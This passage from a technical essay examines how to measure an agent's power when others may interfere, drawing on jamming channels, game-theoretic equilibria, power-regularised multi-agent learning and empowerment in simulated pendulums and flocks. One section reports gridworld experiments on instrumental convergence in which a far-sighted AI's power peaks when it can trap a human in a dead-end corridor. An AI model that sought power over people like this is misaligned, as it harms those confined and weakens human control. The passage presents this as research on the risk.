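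- If she wants a display of 0, he presses, and her chance of success is 0.
- If she wants 2, he does not press, and her chance is again 0.
- If she wants 1, he would like to match her action and she would like to avoid the match. Neither can see the other, so the best she can guarantee is 1/2, by tossing a coin.

The sum of squares is $0 + 1/4 + 0$, and its logarithm is −2 bits.

This is lower than the previous section's floor of −1.58 bits, the figure for a person facing three equally likely outcomes that she could not influence. That floor exists because some outcome must happen, so when Ben's policy is the same for every goal, Ann's chances of reaching the three displays add up to at least 1. If Ben behaves differently for each goal, he can reduce the total to 1/2. Heitzig and Potham's argument for setting $\zeta$ to 2 relied on the highest and lowest figures being equally far from zero,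 so it does not apply to this kind of opponent.

The order of moves still matters. The table gives Ann's worst-case figures on the counter when Ben knows her goal (or, for POWER, her reward function).

| Who sees whose button | Empowerment | Goal-attainment power ($\zeta = 2$) | POWER (independent uniform rewards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann sees Ben's | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.58 |
| Neither sees | 0.5 bits | −2 bits | 0.50 |
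| Ben sees Ann's | 0 bits | undefined | 0.42 |

In the top row, Ann is certain to get the middle display and never gets the other two. In the bottom row, all three chances are 0, and zero has no logarithm. If the result were defined as minus infinity, one thwarted person would outweigh everybody else in a planner's total. POWER stays finite, but its value in the bottom row is below 0.5, which is the POWER of somebody stuck with a single outcome. Ann would therefore have more POWER with no button and a display fixed in advance than with a button and this opponent.

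Knowing the goal does not always help an opponent. On the staircase lamp, a blind Ben can use the same coin toss to limit Ann to a 1/2 chance of "on" if she wants it on and a 1/2 chance of "off" if she wants it off, so her figure is −1 bit whether or not he knows which she wants. On the counter, knowing the goal does help, because the best sabotage of one goal is the worst sabotage of another.

### The same problem in communication engineering

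Information theorists have studied hostile interference since the late 1950s, and their results help clarify what a worst-case number of bits guarantees. They usually imagine a sender, a receiver and a jammer. Here Ann is the sender, Ben is the jammer, and a friend, Carol, is the receiver, who watches the display over many rounds and tries to work out what Ann wants to tell her.

*The Capacity of a Class of Channels* (Blackwell, Breiman and Thomasian, 1959) deals with users who know only that their channel belongs to a given class, and who need one method of communicating that works for every channel in it. This is called the compound channel, and it corresponds to a Ben whose behaviour is unknown but constant. Suppose his staircase switch is stuck in an unknown position. Ann and Carol agree that Ann will put her own switch up in the first round. The lamp then reveals the position of Ben's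 switch, and from the second round on they can communicate 1 bit per round. Over many rounds the loss of the first hardly matters, so an opponent who never changes does almost no harm, even if his behaviour is unknown at the start.

The same three mathematicians went on to a harder case, the arbitrarily varying channel, in *The Capacities of Certain Channel Classes Under Random Coding* (1960). In this case the jammer may change his behaviour in every round and in any pattern. (*Compound Arbitrarily Varying Channels* (2021) combines the two cases, so that one part of the interference stays fixed while an adversary changes another at will.) The capacity of the arbitrarily varying channel is the minimax value above, which is 0.5 bits for the counter and 0 for the lamp, provided that Ann and Carol share a random secret that Ben does not know.

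To see why, suppose Ann and Carol have no secret. Ann plans to press in every round for "yes" and in none for "no", and Ben knows the plan. He tosses one coin to decide whether to press in every round or in none. Half the time his choice is the opposite of Ann's, so the display reads 1 in every round and Carol can only guess. More rounds do not help her. Now suppose Ann and Carol have secretly drawn up a random list of rounds in which pressing means "no" instead. Ben cannot imitate a list he has not seen, so in each round there is an even chance that the display reads 0 or 2, which reveals the answer to Carol. After ten rounds, the chance that she still does not know the answer is below one in a thousand.

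Ben's trick in this example is impersonation. He behaves as Ann would if she had a different message, and Carol sees the sum of two possible Anns without knowing which is the real one. *The Arbitrarily Varying Channel with Colored Gaussian Noise* (2019) describes the attack in these terms, with a jammer who randomises according to some other codeword. A device that allows it is called symmetrizable. Formally, Ben needs a rule $J(b \mid a)$ for choosing his own action from an imagined action of Ann's, such that swapping the real and the imagined action makes no difference to what anyone sees:

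$$\sum_b p(o \mid a,b)\,J(b \mid a') \;=\; \sum_b p(o \mid a',b)\,J(b \mid a) \qquad \text{for all } a, a', o.$$

On the counter, the rule is to copy the imagined press, since $a + a'$ equals $a' + a$. The lamp is symmetrizable in the same way. *Tight List-Sizes for Oblivious AVCs under Constraints* (2020) calls the lamp's type of channel, in which the jammer flips the sender's bits, perhaps the simplest nontrivial example.

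Rudolf Ahlswede had shown that without a shared secret, the capacity is either zero or the same as it would be with one. Csiszár and Narayan (1987) showed in *The Capacity of the Arbitrarily Varying Channel Revisited* that it is zero exactly when the channel is symmetrizable. So the counter's 0.5 bits per round drops to 0 if Ben knows everything that Carol knows. But the secret can be short, since its length need only grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as Sarwate and Gastpar (2007) point out in *Rateless codes for AVC models*. If Ann reads the display herself, she can keep the secret in her own memory. Reporting 0.5 bits as her worst-case empowerment over repeated rounds still assumes that such a secret exists.

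### How limits on the opponent restore power

All of this assumes that Ben can do anything his equipment allows, as often as he likes. Csiszár and Narayan also studied jammers whose total interference is limited, and found that the sharp alternative then no longer holds, because the capacity without a secret can be positive but lower than the capacity with one. Suppose Ben can press his button on the counter in only one round out of ten. He has to press about as often as Ann does to impersonate her, so he can't do it if she presses half the time. With the lamp, if Ben can flip his switch up in at most a tenth of the rounds, Ann has 0.53 bits per round instead of 0, provided she and Carol share a secret.

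What Ben can see matters as much as what he can do. Sarwate and Gastpar compare a jammer who must act without seeing the signal to one who sees it first, a case they call "nosy noise". For the counter, their formulas give 0.5 bits if Ben must act without seeing Ann's press and 0 bits if he sees it first. They also show that when the sender and receiver share a secret, the capacity is the same whether the nosy jammer sees the whole message in advance or only the current symbol. So the important thing for Ann is to hide her current press until Ben has committed himself.

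When there is no shared secret, *Codes for Adversaries* (Dey, Jaggi and colleagues, 2024) arranges jammers by how much of the signal they see. At the extremes, a jammer sees nothing or sees the entire transmission before acting. Others see it through noise, after a delay, or only up to the present moment. A jammer who sees the signal up to the present moment can attack in two phases, using a strategy called "babble-and-push" that also appears in *The Capacity of Causal Adversarial Channels* (2022). He first interferes at random while he watches what the sender does. Once he has narrowed down the possible messages, he uses the rest of his budget to push the receiver towards a wrong one. Ben could likewise hinder Ann at random until he has worked out her goal, and then work against it. The choice between an opponent who knows Ann's goal and one who does not is therefore too simple for anything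 that takes more than one step, because Ben may learn her goal from her first moves.

### Training agents to limit each other's power

The measures so far start from everything the others could do. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) uses a milder version. It deals with teams of AI agents that learn together to maximise a common reward. Such teams tend to adopt efficient routines, like assembly lines, in which one failing or hostile member can ruin everyone's work.

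One definition of the power of agent $j$ over agent $i$ is the difference between the reward $i$ can expect if everybody follows their usual policy and the reward $i$ can expect if $j$ takes the most damaging action available for a single time step and then returns to normal. This measure combines two of the three assumptions, with a fixed policy as the baseline and a worst case that lasts one step. A partner who is already doing the worst possible thing therefore has no power by this definition, since no deviation could make matters worse.

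Each agent then maximises its task reward minus $\lambda$ times the power that others have over it. For example, suppose an agent can choose a risky action, which gives a reward of 3 if its partner cooperates and 0 if the partner attacks, or a safe action, which always gives 2. The risky action gives the partner a power of 3, so it scores $3 - 3\lambda$. The safe action scores 2 and is better once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/3. An agent would face the same choice if its partner attacked with probability $\lambda$, because $3(1-\lambda) = 3 - 3\lambda$. Li and Dennis use a general form of this correspondence to prove that an equilibrium always exists, in which every agent does as well as it can on this objective given what the others do. For a single decision, setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the fixed-policy assumption, and setting it to 1 gives the worst-case assumption.

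They tested two training methods in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two agents cook soup. Each agent has a private pot, and they share a third pot that is closer to both. The highest-scoring plan makes nine soups per game and has one agent use the shared pot, but the other agent can then spoil a soup by adding a wrong ingredient. If both agents use their private pots, they make eight. In a second kitchen, called Explosion, a wrong ingredient also carries a penalty of 100,000 points.

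The first method, SBPR, occasionally replaces a partner's action with a harmful one during training. The second, PRIM, subtracts a penalty for the partner's power at every step. The table shows averages over five training runs, with $\lambda = 0.25$ in the ordinary kitchen and 0.0001 in Explosion. The power values are sums over all the steps of a game, so they can exceed the reward.

| Training | Reward, ordinary kitchen | Power over each agent | Reward, Explosion | Power over each agent |
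|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 and 204 | 104.7 | 139,950 and 242,364 |
| SBPR | 94.2 | 118 and 71 | 105.0 | 297,351 and 78,370 |
| PRIM | 94.4 | 86 and 77 | 94.2 | 138 and 132 |

In the ordinary kitchen, PRIM gave up about 10% of the reward and cut the partner's power by around 60%. In Explosion, it nearly eliminated the danger with a similar loss of reward. SBPR mostly failed in Explosion because sabotage with a probability of one in 10,000 rarely appears in the training data. A variant whose saboteur always meddled with whatever was in front of it kept power low, but the reward fell to 65.5.

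The experiments involved few agents, and in the kitchens both agents had the same goal. The results show that learning agents can give up a little efficiency for a lot of safety, but not that this works when agents' aims conflict, although the proof covers such cases. Because the measure considers only one-step deviations, it may also miss the harm a partner could do by departing from its routine for two steps in a row, first to fetch the wrong ingredient and then to drop it in. A later version of the paper, *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024), still leaves longer deviations, other definitions of power and experiments with mixed motives to future work.

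### Robust or too pessimistic?

The advantage of the worst-case figure is that misjudging other people's character can't make it too high. The idle baseline missed Ben's master switch, but if he has one, the worst-case figure for Ann's lamp falls from 1 bit to 0, even if he has never touched the switch and never will. The figure reflects power that others hold over Ann but don't use, like that of a kindly master. Many philosophers of freedom regard being under such power as a loss of freedom in itself.

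Almost anyone nearby could take away most of Ann's power. Any driver could run her over, and any passer-by could push her down the stairs. Her worst-case figure, taken literally, is therefore close to zero wherever other people are around. It can't help an engineer decide where to put a pedestrian crossing, because a sufficiently malicious driver would make every location equally useless.

Having more people makes this worse, since the assumption in effect treats them as a single conspiracy. *Detecting Symmetrizability in Physical Systems* (2025) shows that if a device is drawn at random, and Ann has $X$ actions and there are $Y$ outcomes, a jammer can almost never impersonate her when he has fewer than $(X-1)Y/2 + 1$ options. With ten actions and ten outcomes, he needs at least 46. Five people who can each press a button or not have only 32 joint actions, but six have 64. Devices with a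 regular structure can be more vulnerable. The counter, for example, is symmetrizable even though Ben has only two options, which would be too few for a random device of its size.

Alex Turner considered a worst-case definition of POWER for several agents and dropped it. In the comments under Stavrianos's post, he recalls thinking at first that power might be the ability to enforce your will against everyone else's best efforts, with the others minimising your reward for any goal you chose. He decided this wasn't quite right, though he doesn't say exactly why, and was stuck for some time before he and Stavrianos settled on holding the others' strategies fixed. Another commenter pointed out a drawback of the change, which is that you now have to find out what the other players will actually do, while the worst-case definition doesn't require this.

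Information theorists have run into the same difficulty. Dey and colleagues describe average-case models as possibly too optimistic and worst-case models as possibly too pessimistic, and most of their book is about models between the two. For Ann's lamp, one compromise is to assume that Ben leaves the master switch on but turns it off one time in ten without her seeing. She then has 0.76 bits, compared with 1 bit in the idle baseline and 0 bits in the worst case, which seems a fairer description of life with an unreliable housemate. But the one-in-ten rate is partly a forecast of Ben's behaviour, as is any limit on how often he interferes, what he sees or which actions he would never take. A modeller who makes the worst case more realistic in this way therefore brings back some of the risk of being wrong about him. Some limits are safer to rely on because they restrict what the other party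 can do, not merely what it is likely to do. Examples are a lock on the master switch and a robot's binding commitment of the kind that Heitzig and Potham's 2025 metric rewards.

A person can also prepare for the worst without settling for the worst-case result. Sarwate and Gastpar, who call the usual worst-case capacity "unduly pessimistic" in some settings, designed codes with no fixed length. The sender keeps transmitting until the receiver, who gets rough estimates of how bad the interference has been, signals that enough has come through. The message takes longer the more a jammer interferes, with very little delay if the jammer is idle, and the sender doesn't have to know beforehand how much interference there will be.

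## What changes if the others respond in their own interest?

Most people around Ann pursue their own goals rather than acting out of habit or trying to thwart her, and their choices depend partly on what they expect her to do. Under the best-response assumption, Ann's power is what she can achieve while Ben plays his part in an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only their own strategy.

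Assuming that Ben responds in his own interest takes more information than the other two assumptions. For a fixed policy, a modeller needs evidence of how Ben behaves, and for the worst case, only a list of what he can do. To work out his best response, the modeller also has to know what he wants. This is awkward because the main attraction of these measures of power is that they don't depend on people's actual goals.

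The modeller can get around this in two ways. One is to assume a probability distribution over the goals each person might have and work out what everyone would do for each goal. The other is to assume that everyone aims to maximise their own empowerment. Both reintroduce an assumption about what people want.

### The counter when both people have goals

In an earlier example, Ben was equally likely to want the two-button counter to show 0, 1 or 2. Here Ann also has a goal, which is equally likely to be any of the three and independent of his. Each knows their own goal but not the other's, and neither can see the other's button.

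A person who wants 0 or 2 already knows what to do. Only someone who wants 1 has to think about the other player, because they need to do the opposite of what the other does.

In one equilibrium, both people follow the same strategy. Anyone who wants 1 tosses a coin to decide whether to press, so each person presses half the time. Pressing and not pressing are then equally good for someone who wants 1, so neither person has a reason to change. Each person's goal-attainment power at $\zeta = 2$ is about −0.42 bits, the same as Ann's in the earlier example.

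Now suppose they have a convention that Ann presses when she wants a 1, and Ben does not press when he wants a 1. Ann then presses if she wants 1 or 2, which is two times in three, and Ben presses only if he wants 2, which is one time in three. This is also an equilibrium, because when Ann wants 1, she succeeds with probability 2/3 if she presses and 1/3 if she doesn't. Ben has the same chances if he follows or breaks the convention when he wants 1.

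| Equilibrium | Ann's chances for 0, 1, 2 | Ben's chances for 0, 1, 2 | Power of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | −0.42 bits |
| Ann presses for 1 | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 0 bits |
| Ben presses for 1 | 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | 0 bits |

There are no other equilibria. The buttons, the display and the distribution of goals are identical in all three rows, yet a convention gives both people 0.42 bits more than tossing coins does. So the rules and the goals don't determine Ann's power. The modeller also has to find out which convention, if any, she and Ben follow. The obvious way is to watch how they behave, which is the same evidence needed to compute a fixed-policy figure. Heitzig and Potham avoid the problem by giving each person fixed beliefs about the others.

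The same convention raises Ann's empowerment only from 0.5 to 0.54 bits, because it affects her empowerment only by making Ben slightly more predictable. With POWER, no such convention exists if each person's reward for each display is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Pressing is then the better choice under exactly half of all possible reward functions, however often the other person presses. (Replacing every reward $r$ with $1-r$ reverses the preference, and the two sets of rewards are equally likely.) The only equilibrium is for each person to press half the time, which gives each a POWER of 0.58. Whether there are several equilibria can therefore depend on the distribution of goals, which the modeller had to assume.

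It also matters whether people know each other's goals. Suppose they do, and they follow one of the conventions when both want 1. Suppose also that a person whose goal is out of reach still acts as they normally would for that goal. Each person then gets a 1 whenever they want it, but gets a 0 or a 2 only if the other wants the same thing. Their chances of getting a 0, 1 or 2 when they want it are therefore 1/3, 1 and 1/3, which gives each person 0.29 bits of power. In the previous section, an opponent who knew Ann's goal reduced her power to −2 bits. A self-interested Ben who knows her goal leaves her with more power than if he didn't know it, because he uses the knowledge to get what he wants rather than to stop her.

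### Who commits first

In an equilibrium, each person's policy is a best reply to the other's, but this doesn't explain how they arrive at those policies. If Ann can announce that she will press whenever she wants a 1, and Ben believes her, his best reply is to play his half of the convention. Both gain 0.42 bits over tossing coins, and Ann has no reason to do anything other than what she announced.

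Committing to an action is different from committing to a rule. Suppose Ann has to press or refrain where Ben can see, before he acts. If Ben wants a 1, he now gets it for certain, and his power is 0.58 bits. Ann's is lower, but how much lower depends on what Ben does when he can no longer succeed, such as when he wants a 0 and Ann has already pressed. Self-interest doesn't determine his choice then, because he doesn't care which action he takes. If out of habit he still presses when he wants a 2 and leaves his button alone when he wants a 0, Ann's chances of getting a 0, 1 or 2 are 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and her power is −0.58 bits. If he tosses a coin in such cases, her power is −0.42 bits.

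In Chicken, the driver who visibly commits first wins, but moving first on the counter is a disadvantage, because Ben learns something useful from Ann's move and isn't forced to give way.

### When everyone seeks empowerment

The other option is to assume that everybody maximises their own empowerment. On the counter, if neither Ann nor Ben can see the other's button, the only equilibrium is for each to press half the time, which gives each of them 0.5 bits. This is the same as Ann's worst-case figure in the previous section, where Ben tries to destroy her empowerment. The figures match because Ben has to vary what he does to give his own button as much effect as possible, and on this device, varying it as much as possible also reduces Ann's empowerment the most.

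Oddly, Ben's coin tosses count as noise in Ann's figure as if he really made them, even though they are hypothetical and only serve to measure what he could do.

Shah and colleagues apply the same idea to physical systems in which many agents move at once. They model the agents as an interference channel, an engineering term for radio links that each have their own sender and receiver but share the airwaves, so every sender's signal leaks into the other receivers. An agent's actions are the signal, its own future state is the receiver, and the other agents' actions are interference. The counter works differently because Ann and Ben both read the same display.

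Starting from the path the system would follow without any control, Shah and colleagues compute how a small change in the actions of agent $m$ over the next $t$ steps would alter what agent $n$ senses at the end. Call this effect $G_{nm}$. Each agent then "probes" the system with random actions, at least on paper. These follow a bell curve, and their spread is a matrix $S_n$ whose total size may not exceed a budget $P_n$. The noise that agent $n$ has to contend with is its sensor noise $Z_n$ plus everybody else's probing:

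$$N_n = Z_n + \sum_{m \neq n} G_{nm}\, S_m\, G_{nm}^{\top}.$$

Its empowerment is the most information that its own probing can carry through this noise:

$$E_n = \max_{S_n}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\big|\,G_{nn} S_n G_{nn}^{\top} + N_n\,\big|}{|N_n|},$$

where the vertical bars stand for determinants. If the sensor gives a single reading, this is just half the logarithm of one plus the ratio of signal to noise. For example, an agent whose signal is 15 times as strong as its sensor noise has $\tfrac12\log_2 16 = 2$ bits. If a neighbour adds interference four times as strong as the sensor noise, that drops to $\tfrac12\log_2(1 + 15/5) = 1$ bit.

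An agent with several independent ways of affecting what it senses has to divide its budget among them. The best division is called water-filling, because the budget settles like water poured into a basin whose floor is higher where there is more noise, so most of it collects where there is less noise. But the noise depends on how the other agents have divided their budgets. The method therefore goes through the agents one at a time, finds each one's best division while holding the others' fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. Each step is a best response, so if the process stops, it has reached an equilibrium.

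### Does the process stop, and where?

Radio engineers have studied this question in detail. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a radio link and 10 units of signal strength to divide between two frequency bands. Noise in each band has strength 1, and each person's signal reaches the other's receiver at $h$ times the strength it has at their own ($h$ can exceed 1, for example when the other person's transmitter is closer). The formula for link capacity gives the following figures.

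| Leakage $h$ | Both spread over both bands | Each keeps to a separate band | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.23 bits each | 3.46 bits each | only spreading |
| 0.5 | 2.56 bits each | 3.46 bits each | only spreading |
| 2 | 1.08 bits each | 3.46 bits each | spreading, or separate bands (two ways) |

With little leakage, spreading out is the only equilibrium and also the better arrangement. At $h = 0.5$ it is still the only equilibrium, but both people would do better in separate bands. They can't stay there, because each would gain by spilling into the other's band. *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel* (2009) identifies cases like this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves both worse off. With strong leakage, keeping apart becomes an equilibrium too, and like the convention on the counter it is much better for both. *Optimal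 Linear Precoding Strategies for Wideband Non-Cooperative Systems based on Game Theory* (2007) also finds, more generally, that users spread over the whole range when interference is weak and that several equilibria with separate bands exist when it is strong.

In *On the Nash Equilibria in Decentralized Parallel Interference Channels*, Rose, Perlaza and Debbah (2011) worked out exactly when there is only one equilibrium for two links and two bands. Except in rare cases, there are either one or three. In the example above, the dividing line is $h = 1$. In the paper's simulations, both the best and the worst equilibria were better on average when each sender could use only one band. At $h = 0.5$, for instance, forbidding Ann and Ben to split their signals raises each of them from 2.56 to 3.46 bits.

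Giving Ann an extra option can lower her computed empowerment when the others respond in their own interest, because they may behave differently once they know she has it. If nothing else changes, an extra option never lowers it when the others follow a fixed policy or do their worst, because a rational person can always ignore the option.

Shah and colleagues state that their process reaches a single equilibrium from any starting point, under conditions set out by Wang (2025), in *Convergence of Iterative Water-Filling in Multi-User Non-Cooperative Power Control*. The central condition is that one round of best responses must bring any two sets of choices closer together. If $\Phi(p)$ is everyone's best response to the choices $p$, there has to be a number $\beta$ below 1 such that

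$$\lVert \Phi(p) - \Phi(q) \rVert \le \beta\, \lVert p - q \rVert$$

for all $p$ and $q$. Differences between starting points then shrink to nothing. In practice, this means that agents must affect themselves more than they affect each other. Scutari, Palomar and Barbarossa (2008), in *The MIMO Iterative Waterfilling Algorithm*, studied the version with matrices, which is the kind that Shah and colleagues use. They proved that an equilibrium always exists, and that it is unique if every receiver gets little enough interference or every sender causes little enough.

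If interference is too strong, Wang notes, the process may cycle. Suppose that $h = 2$ and that Ann and Ben both start with everything in the first band. If they revise their choices simultaneously, they both move to the second band, then both move back, and so on forever. If they take turns, Ann moves to the second band and Ben stays in the first, which he now has to himself, with 3.46 bits. A standard way to prevent cycling is to move only part of the way towards the best response each time. If both go halfway, they end up spread evenly over the two bands, where neither wants to change and each has 1.08 bits. All three procedures start from the same point and use the same rules, so here the choice of algorithm determines how much power the people have.

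### Pendulums and flocks

This trouble does not arise in the experiments of Shah and colleagues, because each agent's sensor reads only a single angle in both test systems. An agent's best plan is therefore always to put the whole budget into whichever pattern of actions moves that angle most. Interference from the others lowers the agent's empowerment but doesn't change its plan. So there is only one equilibrium, however strongly the agents affect each other, and a single round of best responses finds it. This makes the figures well defined, but the experiments do not test what the method does when several equilibria exist.

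When the agents choose an actual action, they return to the idle baseline and assume that everyone else will do nothing. Under that assumption, an egoistic agent tries to raise its own empowerment, and an altruistic one tries to raise a partner's. In practice, each follows the gradient of that empowerment from the current state. The equilibrium therefore applies only to hypothetical probing, and the agents' actual moves need not be best responses to each other.

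In the first test, two motorised pendulums hang side by side, with an elastic tendon joining their tips. Each agent can turn only its own hinge. When a pendulum is balanced upright, a small push in either direction has a large effect on its later angle. Shah and colleagues varied the strength of the two motors and looked 1.3 seconds ahead.

When two egoists differed greatly in strength, the stronger one usually swung upright and stayed there, holding the weaker one down through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright together. Both then had high empowerment, though generally less than the dominant agent in an unequal pair. An egoist with a maximum torque below about 0.5 never got upright. When the right-hand agent was altruistic instead, the left-hand one got upright over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it would have failed against another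 egoist. The stronger the helper was, the weaker the agent it could help.

The second test used a simulated flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Each agent could also steer, and sensed only its own heading. Without steering, average empowerment fell steadily as the flock lined up, because an individual's attempts to turn made less and less difference. When every agent steered to maximise its own empowerment, the flock never lined up. Instead, it formed a band in which two streams moved in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher than it did without steering.

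In a flock of 100, Shah and colleagues then made one agent an egoistic leader and had all the others act to increase the leader's empowerment, which rose. The other 99 gave up their own freedom to turn and lined up with one another so that the leader could differ from them, and it flew in the opposite direction.

The 99 helpers in this last experiment do not act in their own interest, but the algorithm that computes the leader's empowerment still assumes that each one probes the system to maximise its own empowerment, and counts that probing as interference. A calculation based on the helpers' real aims would use different interference and might give a different value for the leader's empowerment.

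Computing time is another reason for the simplifications. Every round adds up the interference between all pairs of agents, so the work grows with the square of their number. A flock of 125 has 15,500 pairs, counting each direction separately. Most of these pairs hardly matter, since the influence between agents fell by a factor of about 700 from the nearest group of pairs to the next nearest. Leaving out distant pairs would make large flocks manageable.

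Modeling the other people's goals would take more computation. If ten people each have three possible goals and everybody knows everyone else's, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations of goals, each with its own equilibrium or set of equilibria. Using predictions of the others' policies instead avoids this extra computation.

### A human who learns first and an AI that responds

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, try to avoid the problem of several equilibria by letting only one side respond. In their experiments, a human and an AI share a small grid. The human learns first, as if no other agent were present. For each of many reward functions, the program finds the human's best policy while the AI moves at random. It then freezes that policy and trains the AI, which has its own reward functions, to do as well as possible against it. The idea is that a powerful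 AI would learn so much faster than people that their policies would seem fixed to it.

Both parties' POWER is then an average over pairs of reward functions $(R_H, R_A)$ drawn from a joint distribution:

$$\text{POWER}_H(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,V_H^{\pi_H}(s \mid \pi_A) - R_H(s)\,\big],$$

$$\text{POWER}_A(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,V_A^{\pi_A}(s \mid \pi_H) - R_A(s)\,\big].$$

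Here $s$ is the position of both agents, $\pi_H$ and $\pi_A$ are their policies, and $V$ is the total reward an agent can expect from $s$ onwards, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$ per step. The remaining terms leave out the starting reward and rescale the result, as in the original definition of POWER.

The two formulas look alike but measure different things. The AI's POWER is the best it could do against this human, while the human's POWER is what the human gets by keeping the policy learned before the AI arrived. A human who relearned in response to the AI would do at least as well against the same AI policy, and possibly much better, so the human's POWER in these experiments includes a penalty for failing to adapt.

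With the same procedure on the counter, Ann would learn while Ben acts at random, so she tosses a coin when she wants 1. Ben, now an AI, then learns the best reply to each of her three policies and tosses a coin when both actions are equally good. Ann's goal-attainment power is −0.42 bits and the AI's is 0.26 bits. The AI does better because it can adapt to her goal, while she never learns anything about its goals.

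The first two-agent experiment used a three-by-three grid. Each agent could occupy any of the nine cells, and both could share a cell, which gives 81 joint states. The experimenters calculated each agent's POWER in every state and then the correlation between the two agents' values.

If the human and the AI always had identical reward functions, the correlation was 1 by definition, since both received the same reward at every moment. The human even had slightly more POWER standing in a corner with the AI in the centre (0.921) than when their positions were swapped (0.914). An AI that shares the human's goals and is better at pursuing them can use a good position more effectively than the human can.

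When the reward functions were independent, the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's was about −0.5. States that were good for the AI tended to be bad for the human, although neither wanted to harm the other and they could not get in each other's way. The experimenters then drew identical reward functions some of the time and independent ones otherwise. The POWER correlation rose to zero only when the correlation between the rewards reached about 0.2.

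The agents have unrelated goals and can walk through each other, but their interests are still opposed, probably because each reward function assigns a separate random number to every *joint* state. The human therefore cares as much about the AI's position as about their own. An AI with many moves available can take the pair to many joint states that the human doesn't like. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own position, and they could still overlap, the AI's movements would not have affected the human at all. The negative correlation is therefore evidence about agents who want different things from a situation they share, rather than about agents who have nothing to do with each other.

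Harris and simonsdsuo repeated the experiment with independent goals in a maze of 31 cells, which has 961 joint states. They also ran a version in which the two agents could not occupy the same cell, so one could block the other. The table shows the correlation between the human's and the AI's POWER.

| Planning horizon | Agents can overlap | Agents can block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short ($\gamma = 0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
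| Long ($\gamma = 0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking made the conflict milder for short-sighted agents, because both lost POWER when they stood next to each other and so shared an interest in staying apart, but it made the conflict worse for far-sighted agents. The AI then had its highest POWER when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to seal it off. This advantage appeared fairly suddenly when $\gamma$ rose above about 0.9. Being able to confine the human was useful for many of the AI's possible goals, even though the AI did not aim to harm the human.

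The experimenters acknowledged that correlation is a crude measure of shared interests, since two sets of rewards can agree almost everywhere and still clash in the one state that the AI most wants to reach. The human's POWER may also depend on how the AI behaves while the human is learning, and they tested only random behaviour. They considered the model useful for the extreme case of a dominant AI, but not for a period in which people and AI systems adapt to each other at similar speeds. For the same reason, it is of little use for analysing a chess game between equal players, where each has to be ready for whatever the other does.

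## How has game theory valued a group when outsiders can react?

Game theorists faced the same problem with payoffs in money long before anyone measured empowerment in bits. Cooperative game theory studies players who can make binding agreements. It starts by assigning each group $S$, which may have only one member, a worth $v(S)$, the total payoff its members can secure together. The function $v$ is called the characteristic function. If outsiders can affect the members' payoffs, $v(S)$ is undefined until we specify how the outsiders behave, just as Ann's empowerment is undefined until we specify how Ben behaves.

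Suppose three firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, at a price of 12 minus their total output (but never below zero). If all three act as a cartel, they do best by producing 2 each, which sets the price at 6 and earns them 36 in total. If each chooses its own output, then in equilibrium each produces 3, the price is 3, and each earns 9. The amount a firm or a pair of firms could earn outside the cartel depends on what the others do.

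| What the outsiders do | Worth of one firm | Sum for the three firms | Worth of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood the market (alpha) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respond separately (gamma) | 9 | 27 | 16 |
| Keep their equilibrium outputs of 3 (delta) | 9 | 27 | 20.25 |
| Merge and respond as one firm | 16 | 48 | 16 |
| Keep their cartel outputs of 2 | 16 | 48 | 25 |

Two of the sums are 48, although the three firms can never earn more than 36 between them. Each firm could earn 16 if it alone left the cartel and the other two either merged or kept to their cartel outputs. Only one firm can leave alone, so each sum adds profits from three situations that cannot occur together.

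### Hostile outsiders

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded the field with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), defined a group's worth as the total it can guarantee whatever the outsiders do:

$$v(S) = \max_x \min_y \sum_{i \in S} g_i(x,y).$$

Here $x$ is a joint strategy of the members, $y$ is a joint strategy of the outsiders, and $g_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. In the three-firm example, the value of any group smaller than the full cartel is 0, because even a single outsider can produce 12 units and drive the price to zero.

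The formula adds up the members' payoffs, which makes sense if they can share the total like money. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, dropped this assumption. Without side payments, a group's worth is a set of payoff lists, each with one number per member, and there are two ways to define the set. A group is alpha-effective for a list if it has one joint strategy that gives every member at least their number, whatever the outsiders do. It is beta-effective if, for each thing the outsiders might do, it has a joint strategy that gives every member at least their number, even if that strategy differs from case to case. These are the group versions of what Ann can guarantee and what Ben cannot prevent.

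The two gave the same number of bits for one person facing hidden simultaneous moves, and they also coincide for a group whose members can pay each other. Aumann gave an example in which they differ for a group whose members can't. Two partners jointly choose left or right, and an outsider makes the same choice separately. If everyone chooses left, the first partner gains 1 and the second loses 1. If everyone chooses right, the first loses 1 and the second gains 1. Otherwise neither gains or loses. The partners want neither of them to lose on average. If they know that the outsider chooses left 70% of the time, they can choose left 30% of the time, and both average zero. But no single probability of choosing left works against every outsider, so they can't guarantee this result. If the partners could pay each other, they could guarantee it, because their gains and losses always cancel out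 and the one who gained could compensate the other.

Although alpha is more intuitive, Aumann thought beta might turn out to be more significant because players who meet repeatedly can retaliate. He looked for outcomes of infinitely repeated games from which no group would want to deviate, given how the others would respond. The payoffs in these outcomes are exactly those that no group can improve on in the beta sense.

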